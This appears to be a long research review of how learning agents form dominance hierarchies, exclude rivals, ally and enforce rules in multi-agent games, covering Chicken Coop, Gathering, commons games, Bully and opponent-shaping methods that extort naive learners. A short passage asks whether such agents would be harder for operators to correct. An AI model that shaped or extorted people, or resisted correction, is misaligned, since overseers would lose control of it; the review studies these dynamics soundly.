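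The hierarchies may therefore have lasted because the agents changed too slowly to lose their ranks during the experiment. Running the slow-learning groups for much longer would help settle this. It would also help to record whether ranks change gradually or after one unusually large update. Since each agent uses the same network against all its opponents, an update that improves its play against one could disrupt its relationship with another.

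The agents also never differed in capability. They had the same payoffs and learning algorithm, and a clash reduced both agents' payoffs by the same amount, so no agent could become better at fighting. As in van Doorn and colleagues' model, a subordinate yields only because its rival will not yield. The results therefore can't show whether the hierarchy would survive a change in strength.

The environment could include such a change. Suppose a settled subordinate became tougher, so that a clash reduced its payoff by less than 10. Challenging a dominant that always played hawk would benefit it only if a clash reduced its payoff by less than 2. Even then it might keep yielding for a long time, because an agent that plays hawk in 1% of rounds would test its new strength against a given opponent only about once per generation.

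Chicken Coop also removes a reason to challenge that animals may have. Because each episode lasts one round, training doesn't reward an agent for losing now to gain a higher rank later. A subordinate that takes its superior's place gains 7 at every later meeting, while each failed challenge leaves it 8 worse off than yielding. An agent that could plan ahead and expected its superior to give in might accept as many as eight clashes if ten more meetings followed the takeover. Rachum and colleagues suggest trying opponent-shaping algorithms, which let an agent consider how its behaviour will affect what others learn.

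Membership stayed the same throughout the main experiment, and the transfers replaced several agents at once with untrained newcomers. These experiments therefore don't show what happens when one agent leaves a settled group and the others keep learning. In Pósfai and D'Souza's model, such a departure can set off a series of rank reversals.

### People with unequal abilities

Chicken Coop leaves out differences in ability, but an experiment with people includes them. In *How dominance hierarchies emerge from conflict*, Przepiorka, Rutten and colleagues (2020) had volunteers play a variant of the hawk-dove game in small groups. Players knew how abilities were distributed in their group. The researchers varied whether players knew their own ability and whether they could see how their partners had fared in earlier interactions.

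Players learned about each other's abilities through conflict, which reduced later conflict, as Przepiorka and colleagues had predicted. Their model matched the general pattern better than the exact amount of conflict, so they also explored whether gender, attitudes to risk or a competitive personality could explain the difference. Szekely and Gambetta (2020, *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*) report that hierarchies emerged when players could learn each other's reputations for fighting ability.

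Szekely and Gambetta then directly tested the effect of information about toughness. They measured toughness by how long volunteers could hold a wall sit, a painful sitting position against a wall. In their game, a challenger with 3 units could try to take the resources of an opponent with 10. If the opponent yielded, the two swapped amounts. If the opponent resisted, they competed in another wall sit, and the winner got 6 units and the loser got nothing.

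With these payoffs, fighting is worth more than the 3 units from backing down only if a player has a better than even chance of winning. The two players can't both have such a chance, so if they agreed about who was tougher, one of them should always back down. In the experiment, only the challenger received information about the opponent, but this still reduced fighting.

People in these experiments yield partly because they have learned who is likely to win, whereas a Chicken Coop agent learns only who is likely to press. If a low-ranked player's ability improved, information about the change could prompt a challenge or persuade a superior to yield without a fight. Both experiments examined how information affects conflict, and neither tested what happens when a subordinate becomes stronger.

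### Whether such agents would be easier to interpret and correct

Rachum and colleagues propose giving dominance-seeking agents the abilities of large AI models trained on text and images, then having them work together on real tasks. They hypothesise that these agents' decisions might be easier for people to interpret and correct, because people would recognise a decision process like their own.

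Once a Chicken Coop group has settled, we can predict nearly every move if we know which agent dominates each of the 15 pairs. But this doesn't explain how the agents came to behave that way. Someone who sees one agent consistently yield to another might conclude that the yielding agent is weaker or less competent, when in Chicken Coop the two are equally capable.

Some evidence suggests that people like working with ranked agents. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues in which a hierarchy helped people interact with a system and made its agents seem more fluent and trustworthy. However, the designers imposed that hierarchy, and people can trust an agent without understanding it.

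The transfer experiment is a reason to doubt that these agents would be easier to correct. If an operator replaced four members of a group because they had learned the wrong order, the two remaining agents could lead the group back to most of that order. Retraining a single subordinate to stop yielding would cause harmful clashes until its superior learned to yield instead. An operator might therefore need to retrain several agents together. No person gives instructions in Chicken Coop, so the experiments can't show whether agents would accept correction from a person.

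In *Can AI agents learn to be good?*, Rachum (2024) acknowledged that researchers were not yet applying this work to AI safety. Rachum wrote that agents would first need more advanced social behaviour, including an understanding of right and wrong, and then need to apply it to real tasks in ways compatible with human values.

In a later exercise that Rachum treated as a warm-up, six agents learned to cooperate within two teams (Rachum, *Research update*, 2025). The rules strongly encouraged this because agents received no reward for cooperating with the other team. By October 2025, according to another *Research update* (2025), Rachum had moved from social behaviour to a method for finding which moments in training most encouraged an agent to learn a particular behaviour. Such a method might show which early clashes in Chicken Coop made one agent dominant and another subordinate.

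Rachum's publication list includes no later paper on dominance hierarchies, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the six-agent experiment. The released *Chicken Coop* code includes commands for rerunning the main experiments, so other researchers could check the results and add agents of unequal strength without building a new environment.

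## Exclusion and cooperation in shared-resource simulations

A Chicken Coop agent chooses only whether to press or yield. In other experiments, agents move around a grid, gather food and can disable one another, so they must learn both whether and how to attack. These agents often learn exclusion, keeping others away from a resource by force or by occupying it. There is much less evidence that they form dominance relationships.

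DeepMind researchers led the best-known of these experiments between 2017 and 2020. Others still use the same kind of task, and *SocialJax* (2025) collects several into a test suite for learning agents.

### Scarcity and aggression in the Gathering game

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

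Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when hits removed a rival for longer. To see why, suppose two agents share one apple every five steps, so each gets 0.1 per step, and an attack takes ten steps of aiming. The attacker gives up one apple while it aims. If its rival then disappears for 25 steps, the attacker gains 2.5 extra apples by collecting alone. If the rival disappears for only five steps, the attacker gains 0.5, which is less than it gave up. If apples grow faster than one agent can collect them, the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival.

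In the hawk-dove game, equal rivals fight less when losing does more harm, but in Gathering, agents attacked more when the beam was more harmful. An attacker in Gathering suffers only if its rival hits it first, so both agents have a reason to strike early, as in Powell's account of war.

Leibo and colleagues then matched policies learned in harsh environments against policies learned in plentiful ones to estimate the payoffs of aggression and peacefulness. When individual and joint interests conflicted, these payoffs usually formed a prisoner's dilemma, not a hawk-dove game. Two aggressive agents remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Fighting back therefore earns more than gathering peacefully, so a weaker agent has no incentive to accept a subordinate role. However, the comparison covered only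 two kinds of policy, and an agent that stayed out of the beam's reach might have done better than either.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a game in which two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder, so greater capability did not favour aggression or cooperation in general.

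Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive in Gathering, probably because an attacker benefits only after the rival has gone. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

Attacks can also emerge when agents evolve instead of learning from reward. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations of up to about 60,000 agents whose networks change only through mutation. An agent that kills another can eat whatever its victim was carrying. Agents that could see their surroundings evolved better attacking behaviour than agents that could not, and did so more reliably in larger worlds.

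### How agents took over parts of a commons

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), regrowth depends on how many apples the agents leave. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if at least five others are nearby, a 1% chance if there are only one or two, and no chance if there are none. A single hit from another agent's beam removes an agent for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

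An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group learning together went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked apples and soon stopped firing, because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they discovered that hitting a rival left more of the scarce apples for them, and they began to fire even when apples were more plentiful. Total yield and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined.

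The yield recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment, not because they had learned restraint. If twelve agents were each out of the game for 250 of an episode's 1,000 steps, they would put as much pressure on the apples as nine agents who were never removed. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Fighting therefore protected the resource from overuse, whereas in the hawk-dove game it wastes part of what the rivals compete for.

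The agents still fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent collected more if it used the beam, whatever the others did, but the group's total was highest when seven agents did not use it.

The researchers let only one of twelve agents fire, to see whether it would defend a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples. It also kept its area productive while the others exhausted most of the rest of the map. Privileged agents that cannot exclude others may not conserve resources in this way, since language-model agents cast as "kings" in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) often emptied a shared pool within a few rounds.

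Perolat and colleagues then let every agent fire and varied the layout of the walls. Inequality was greater when each region had only one entrance, because an agent could guard the region more easily. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but the other agents never caught up if one region was richer. On maps with several entrances or no interior walls, being the first to learn this gave no such advantage.

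This is some evidence that the advantage of holding a good position can outlast a lead in skill. The researchers identified the leading agent by its success in the first 1,000 episodes, so we would expect some decline afterwards even if its early success was only luck. The lead that lasted is therefore more informative than the one that faded. But the other agents may never have become as skilled as the leader, so the experiment doesn't show that the richer region alone kept it ahead.

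A territory also isn't a dominance hierarchy. Each agent saw all the others as red, so it couldn't recognise one rival as its superior and another as its subordinate. It could learn to avoid a place where others often hit it, but not to yield to the same individual everywhere.

*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents must help to produce a resource, a valuable plant that a common weed crowds out. Small groups learned to water the plant and remove the weed, but only when wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. Foresight encouraged farming in this simulation, though it had encouraged aggression in Gathering.

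In larger groups, cheaters undermined farming by exploiting the work of others. Farming became stable again when agents could pass it on to later generations through social learning. Agents in this model could not make the crop private, so social learning partly served the purpose that a defended territory served in the commons game.

Crowding around food does not by itself show that agents are cooperating or defending a territory. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), learners rewarded only for their own search efficiency gathered. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperators learned to seek richer patches and formed clusters. The clusters were much weaker when defectors learned too, though the behaviour of either cooperators or defectors could explain the difference.

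### Why independent learners failed to form alliances

Two agents that could not hold a territory alone might hold it together, but only if each can rely on the other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in three-player games with a fixed total payoff, where two players can gain only at the third's expense.

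In the Matching game, each of three players chooses one of two actions. If all three match, each gets a third of a point. Otherwise, the player whose action differs gets nothing and the other two split one point equally. If one player always chooses the same action, the other two can each get half a point by both choosing the opposite action.

| Agent's choice | Its payoff if its partner opposes the stubborn player | Its payoff if its partner copies the stubborn player |
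|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 1/2 | 0 |
| Copy | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Copying is never worse, and it is better whenever the partner might copy too. Unless both learners started out already allied, training led them to copy the stubborn player and settle for a third each. Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 three-player games and found that 54% contained some dilemma of this general kind.

In a longer game called Gifting, each of three players starts with five chips and every turn must give one to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins one point, and tied winners split it. Two players that exchange chips can get half a point each and leave the third with nothing. But giving a chip away never directly helps the giver, and an untrained partner is no more likely to give a chip back after receiving one. Agents trained independently soon learned to discard every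 chip, so all three tied.

When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's gifts, the learner being copied began to give. Independent learners could therefore benefit from a reliable partner, but they did not become reliable partners for each other.

The researchers next let agents offer contracts. Each offer named a partner, what that partner would do and what the agent would do in return. If two agents made matching offers, the program forced both to keep their promises. Two agents that could offer contracts consistently allied against a third that couldn't. When all three could, they competed for partners and their rewards became much less steady, roughly as the earlier calculation about changing coalitions would suggest.

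Binding contracts solve the commitment problem by making betrayal impossible. In a second version, an agent could break its promise but lost a point if it did not do what it had promised within six turns. This version was harder to learn, because untrained agents break promises by accident and can most easily avoid the penalty by never signing a contract. Hughes and colleagues had to push agents into random contracts during training. The agents learned to form alliances but gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

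If the same difficulty arises in contests over rank, new ways to make agreements could threaten a dominant agent whose subordinates could already beat it by working together. But Gifting has no ranks or fights, so it does not test this directly. Enforcement did not make the game less exclusive. The total reward stayed the same, and each successful alliance left one agent with nothing.

### Learning to enforce rules that apply to everyone

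Agents can also use punishment to uphold a rule that favours no particular individual. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to gather berries worth four points each. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, cutting the value of every further berry to one point. Without help, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

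The researchers then made eating the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that broke the taboo changed colour in the eyes of the others. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, with these results:

| Target of the punishment | Change for the punisher | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| An agent that did not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

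Agents first learned to stop punishing the innocent, then to hit rule-breakers more often, and only then to eat fewer taboo berries. The payoffs help explain this order. If we ignore the poison, eating a taboo berry gains four points and risks 35, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%. Until others aim well enough to punish violations that often, punishment gives an agent little reason to avoid the berries.

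In another condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. This second rule had no direct use, but it gave agents more practice at punishing and at avoiding punishment. They ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Groups with only the useful rule sometimes went back to punishing innocent agents, but groups with both rules did not. However, the extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because punishing harmless behaviour is wasteful. The version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey useful ones.

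This kind of enforcement needs no hierarchy. An agent may punish another and then be punished by it, depending on what each has eaten. In the pigtailed macaques, by contrast, a few powerful males did much of the policing. The agents learned to operate this system, but Köster and colleagues supplied the rules, the visible marks and the reward for punishing.

### Leaders and followers with a shared goal

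The word "hierarchy" also appears in studies of agents that work towards one goal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. They measured how much a small change in one agent's state would alter another agent's action. If |∇ⱼᵢ| is the sensitivity of j's action to i's state, agent i's score is

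Dᵢ = the sum over the other agents j of (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|).

A high score means the others respond to agent i more than it responds to them. Chen and colleagues call the agent with the highest score the leader. With the target at the top left, the agent that started directly behind the box led while the team pushed it straight ahead. The agent on the right led while they steered it between the obstacles to the left, and the first agent led again at the end. When the researchers repeated the training from six random starting points, one agent led throughout in three cases and the leader changed in the other three.

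Chen and colleagues attribute the changes partly to learning, which they call "effort". But they recorded the changes within single runs of 50 steps after training, so changes in the task are a simpler explanation. Their method also counts any difference in scores as a hierarchy. Three untrained networks would almost certainly score differently too, so a comparison with untrained teams would help show how much of the hierarchy comes from learning.

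In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated agents that do not learn. Each has a fixed ability, mostly inherited from its stronger parent and sometimes altered by mutation. Agents look for food in groups of three, and one becomes the "speaker" while the others listen. Higher ability makes an agent more likely to become the speaker.

Mao and Tino recorded who listened to whom and gave each agent a level, h, chosen so that speakers sit as close as possible to one level above their listeners. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i listened to j, the network's trophic incoherence is

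F = the sum of wᵢⱼ(hⱼ − hᵢ − 1)² / the sum of wᵢⱼ.

F is 0 if every listener is exactly one level below its speaker, and 1 if two agents listen to each other equally often. F does not measure linearity as zoologists define it. If six agents form a perfect line and every pair meets equally often, F is 0.22, because the top agent also speaks to agents several places below it. For a perfect line in a very large group, F approaches 0.33. Mao and Tino's example of a clear hierarchy has an F of about 0.31.

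Over 20 runs for each setting, F stayed above 0.9 when mutations were very small and fell reliably when they were large. The initial differences between agents mattered less. The rule for choosing speakers makes this result less surprising. If the rule's sensitivity to ability were set at 1, the strongest of three agents would have a 37% chance of speaking with abilities of 100, 99.9 and 99.8, and a 67% chance with abilities of 102, 101 and 100. Large mutations keep the larger differences in the population, so the same agents keep speaking.

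An agent that speaks more often does not necessarily take much more food. If three agents have abilities of 102, 101 and 100 and the strongest speaks, Mao and Tino's formula gives each between 33.0% and 33.7% of the food. Higher ability also helps an agent reproduce, but no agent has to give up its meal to a speaker.

An agent can therefore influence another's actions without dominating it. Drivers steer around an erratic cyclist, but the cyclist does not outrank them. A dominant animal may also respond closely to a subordinate, as male guineafowl do when they chase the rivals ranked just below them. Showing dominance requires a conflict in which the same side repeatedly gives way, and neither measure tests for this.

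An unequal division of work is not evidence of dominance either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), agents digging together learned to divide the work unequally, which kept them out of each other's way. An agent that waits may be helping the team rather than yielding to a superior. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, reports preliminary signs of a hierarchy of attention among language-model agents, which is also a form of influence.

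### Which conditions lead to exclusion, rank or cooperation

| Condition | Experiment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce food and long removals | Gathering | More attacks |
| Regions with one entrance | Commons game | Exclusion and inequality |
| Several entrances or no interior walls | Commons game | No lasting advantage for the first to learn |
| Enforceable contracts | Gifting | Two agents ally and the third loses |
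| Visible offences and rewards for punishing them | Berry game | Agents enforce and obey shared rules |
| A shared goal | Box-pushing | Influence often shifts with the task |
| Recognisable rivals and clashes that harm both sides | Chicken Coop | Ranks |

When resources are scarce, agents have a reason to exclude each other, and they can do so if they have a weapon. Walls seem to affect whether an advantage lasts, since an agent that can attack anywhere but cannot guard an area must keep winning new encounters. Perolat and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence for this, because they changed the walls on three of their maps while keeping the number and arrangement of apples the same. Comparisons between different games are weaker evidence, because the games also differ in rewards, group sizes and learning algorithms.

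Chicken Coop has two features that may explain why ranks formed there and not in the other games. Its agents can tell their opponents apart, unlike agents in the commons game. Yielding to an aggressive opponent also earns more than fighting back, which was usually not true in Gathering. Researchers could test this explanation by giving each agent in the commons game its own colour and making every shot reduce the shooter's reward. If ranks depend on these features, agents should begin to retreat from particular rivals wherever they meet, not only at the entrance to a defended region.

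## When one learning agent is more capable than the other

The agents that formed ranks in Chicken Coop had equal ability. Researchers have also paired learning agents of unequal ability, but the difference usually exists before the agents meet. These experiments therefore show which advantages help an agent become dominant, but don't test whether an established order lasts. An advantage in power has a predictable effect. In the commons game, for example, the only armed agent drove the others out of its area. The effects of foresight and learning speed are less obvious, because an agent can also become dominant by adapting less than its opponent.

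### Commitment against a learner

An agent that learns from reward eventually yields to a rival that always plays hawk. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, used this principle to build a strategy called Bully. Bully calculates the opponent's best reply to each of its possible moves, then chooses the move that earns it the most given that reply and plays that move every round.

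In this version of Chicken, two doves get 3 each and two hawks get 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3.5 and the dove gets 1.5. Bully always plays hawk because the best reply to hawk is dove, which gives Bully 3.5. If Bully played dove, the best reply would be hawk, and Bully would get 1.5.

Its opponents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of what each move is worth and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. After each round, the learner updates the estimate for the move it played, shifting it a tenth of the way towards the result.

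Suppose a learner has long dominated a rival that always yielded, so the learner values hawk at 3.5 and dove at 3. Bully then replaces the rival. The table leaves out the learner's occasional random moves and the part of the rule that counts later rounds.

| Rounds played | Estimate for hawk | Estimate for dove | Clashes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.39 | 5 |
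| 30 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 12 |
| 60 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 16 |

The learner plays hawk three times, gets 1 each time and switches to dove. Dove now earns only 1.5, so its estimate falls too, and the learner switches back and forth between the two. After the 16th clash, its estimate for hawk is below 1.5, and its estimate for dove can never fall that low. From then on the learner always yields, and the two agents' ranks are reversed. Bully earns 170 over the 60 rounds, compared with 90 if it had yielded throughout.

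In the experiment, Bully averaged about 3.37 per round against learners over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. It fell short of 3.5 because the learners moved at random a tenth of the time and so played hawk in about 5% of rounds. Two of the simplest learners averaged 2.45 when they played each other, because chance usually decided which one became dominant.

In this game, a pair earned less in total when one agent dominated the other. When two learners that could remember their own last move played each other, they averaged 2.87 each, because both played dove most of the time. Their combined payoff was 5.74, compared with about 4.85 for one such learner and Bully.

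Bully needs an opponent that adapts and a game where yielding is the best reply to aggression. Two Bullies would clash in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to defection is to defect, and Bully averaged only about 1.2. A strategy called Godfather, which cooperates but punishes defection, averaged about 2.95 against a learner with memory.

Bully is no stronger than its opponent, and it doesn't learn. Littman and Stone note that two clever opponents would therefore each have a reason to delay learning as long as possible. A slow learner is also harder to displace. If the learner in the table moved its estimates by a hundredth instead of a tenth, Bully would need 161 clashes to make it yield permanently.

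### Shaping what an opponent learns

An opponent-shaping agent takes account of how its own moves will change what its opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential method of this kind, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A naive learner treats its opponent's policy as fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies and V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, a naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

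V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent would make in one naive learning step. That change depends on how the first agent plays, so LOLA may favour behaviour that does worse now but makes the opponent easier to exploit.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in a harsher version of Chicken. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks lose 100 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 1 and the dove loses 1. Suppose B plays hawk 2% of the time and learns naively. It raises its probability of playing hawk by 0.01 for every point it expects to gain by playing hawk instead of dove, and lowers it by 0.01 for every point it expects to lose. A can play hawk 2% or 3% of the time.

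| A plays hawk | A's payoff now | B plays hawk after its next learning step | A's payoff then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.04 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 3% | −0.05 | 0% | +0.03 |

A naive learner in A's place would become less aggressive because it considers only the current payoff, but a LOLA agent would become more aggressive because it predicts that B will back down. If B were also a LOLA agent, it would become more aggressive too. *COLA* (2022) describes this as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

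The calculation also depends on how fast B learns. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) notes that the learning rate a LOLA agent assumes for its opponent may differ from the real one. If B learned ten times more slowly than A assumed, A would get −0.042 after B's next step by playing hawk 3% of the time, and −0.037 by staying at 2%. Trying to shape a slow learner can therefore leave an agent worse off, at least in the short term.

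Lu and colleagues developed M-FOS, a method with a longer time horizon. It treats each episode as one move in a longer game and lets the opponent learn between moves. Training rewards the shaping agent for its total payoff over 100 of these learning steps. M-FOS works without access to the opponent's learning rule. The table gives each agent's average payoff in Chicken.

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
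|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.00 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −0.94 | −0.01 |

Both shaping methods got almost the full payoff of a dominant agent against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents crashed in most rounds. More surprisingly, M-FOS became the subordinate against LOLA, even though it had more foresight. LOLA tended to commit to playing hawk after a single update, while M-FOS had to start from a random policy. Foresight helped M-FOS only if it could act before its opponent had committed. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

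Two M-FOS agents avoided disaster, but their average score of −0.01 doesn't show whether one dominated the other. Two agents that always yield would average 0. The average across many pairs would also be about 0 if one agent dominated in each pair and chance decided which one.

### When both agents can shape each other

More recent work has mostly used the prisoner's dilemma, where shaping can produce extortion. An extorter rewards cooperation just enough to make cooperating its opponent's best choice, but keeps most of the gain. Suppose two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector that meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. If an extorter cooperates in five of every seven rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, the extorter averages 1.29 per round and the opponent 0.43. The opponent still does better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection,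 so it has a reason to accept the unequal split, much as a subordinate does.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could observe an opponent's learning over many episodes. These agents extorted naive learners. When two extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each one's policy gave the other an incentive to cooperate more. This worked only if the agents also trained against naive learners, and a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

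Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two agents harvest apples, which grow faster if somebody cleans a polluted river. Each agent can temporarily freeze the other. The more capable, learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning and freeze their partners less often. The naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. Two learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly.

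*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) produced similar behaviour with a simpler method. The agents played half their episodes against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They were not told which opponent they faced, so they learned to work this out and adapt within the 100 rounds of an episode.

This ability to adapt made the agents easier to exploit. When Weis and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorters trained together, they again moved towards cooperation. The agents ended up defecting if the researchers removed the fixed strategies from training. They also defected if they were told who they were facing, because they no longer needed to adapt. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, identification helped to create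 ranks.

Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models and larger groups. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a naive language-model agent updates after every episode, while a shaper updates only after seeing several of its opponent's updates. Advantage Alignment works with more than two agents, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). The method favours actions that benefit another agent if the learner has recently done better than expected, and actions that harm that agent if the learner has done worse.

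A shaper also needs to know whether its opponent can change. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained agents with some partners that could follow only one convention and others that could follow several. The agents learned to test what a partner could do and steer it towards the best convention available. The tasks were cooperative, but the same skill would help in a contest, where a challenger gains nothing by clashing repeatedly with a rival that cannot learn to yield.

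Equal foresight can remove exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it might not remove ranks. Sharing in hawk-dove depends on a believable threat to fight back, and foresight does not make very harmful clashes less harmful.

### The Red King effect

Models of evolving populations give another reason to doubt that the faster learner will become dominant. Biologists often assume that species must keep adapting to hold their place, an idea called the Red Queen effect. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modeled species that benefit each other but have conflicting interests over how to divide the gains. They found that under some conditions, the species that evolves more slowly gets the larger share.

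O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares a slowly evolving population to a driver in a game of Chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. Only the other driver can then avoid a crash, so that driver has to swerve. The slower population has a similar advantage because the faster one adjusts to it first.

The same reasoning applies to two learners that gradually change how often they play hawk. Suppose the resource is worth 4, as in the earlier examples, and both learners start by playing hawk 50% of the time. Each adjusts that rate in proportion to the difference in payoff between hawk and dove, but one adjusts three times as fast.

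| Cost of losing a fight | Hawk is the best reply if the opponent plays hawk less than | When the faster learner reaches that level, the slower one plays hawk | Who becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% of the time | 45% of the time | The slower learner |
| 6 | 67% of the time | 53% of the time | The faster learner |

When fights are very harmful, both learners start by becoming less aggressive. The faster learner soon yields so often that the slower one does better by playing hawk again. When fights are less harmful, both start by becoming more aggressive, and the faster learner becomes so aggressive that the slower one does better by yielding.

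Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found the same dividing line in simulations of 200 agents in two groups. Members of the smaller group met outsiders more often and so adapted faster. When first moves followed the game's mixed equilibrium, the larger group tended to become dominant if losing a fight cost more than twice the resource's value, and the smaller group tended to if it cost less. The effect was clear only when the groups were very unequal in size and the cost was very high or very low. More aggressive first moves favoured the larger, slower-adapting group. This fits the two-learner example, because learners that start out very aggressive must both back down, and the faster one backs down first.

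Other kinds of study offer some support for the idea that slower learners can have an advantage. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) reports that when two agents adjust their policies by small steps, unequal learning rates can steer them towards an outcome that favours the slower learner. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* tested the idea in a bargaining game with 112 people and describes its results as statistically significant and suggestive. That experiment varied group size, so it did not directly test the effect of how fast individuals learn.

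But the slower side may not keep its advantage. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) added random mutations, which occasionally shift populations between arrangements. In a game equivalent to hawk-dove with V = 4 and C = 12, the slower population did better at first, but the population under stronger natural selection did better in the long run, even though stronger selection makes it adapt faster. A dominant population loses its position in this game mainly by drifting from hawk to dove, and stronger selection makes that less likely. With two populations of 100, raising one's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent in its preferred arrangement to time spent in the other's by 35%. Differences in mutation rate or generation time had no lasting effect.

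Gokhale and Traulsen found that faster evolution may be better in groups even where slower evolution is better in pairs (*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, 2013). Bergstrom said he did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution as such (*In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand*, University of Washington, 2002).

Chicken Coop could test the effect on ranks directly. Its agents do better by yielding when an opponent plays hawk more than 38% of the time, so agents that start out playing hawk near 50% of the time should initially become less aggressive. If the two-learner model applies, giving one of the six agents a lower learning rate should raise its average rank.

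### Changing or replacing an agent after ranks have formed

No published experiment appears to have let learning agents settle into ranks and then made a subordinate more capable or replaced it with a stronger agent. Relevant work may exist under other names, but the closest studies each lack part of this test. Rachum and colleagues moved experienced agents into new groups, but the newcomers were untrained, so the study replaced agents with less capable ones. *TeamTR* (2026) covers replacing one language-model agent in a team with an upgraded version. Its method helps protect the team's performance by limiting how far the new agent's behaviour can depart from the old one's, but the agents share a goal and have no ranks to contest.

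An experiment on conventions suggests that a settled order might respond slowly to new members. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) filled the 24 places in each episode by drawing at random from 12 trained networks. Five of the networks earned more from red berries, and the others preferred blue, green or yellow. The agents learned a convention over many episodes and did not adjust it quickly when the mix changed, although they could have done better by settling on whichever colour suited most of the players in each episode.

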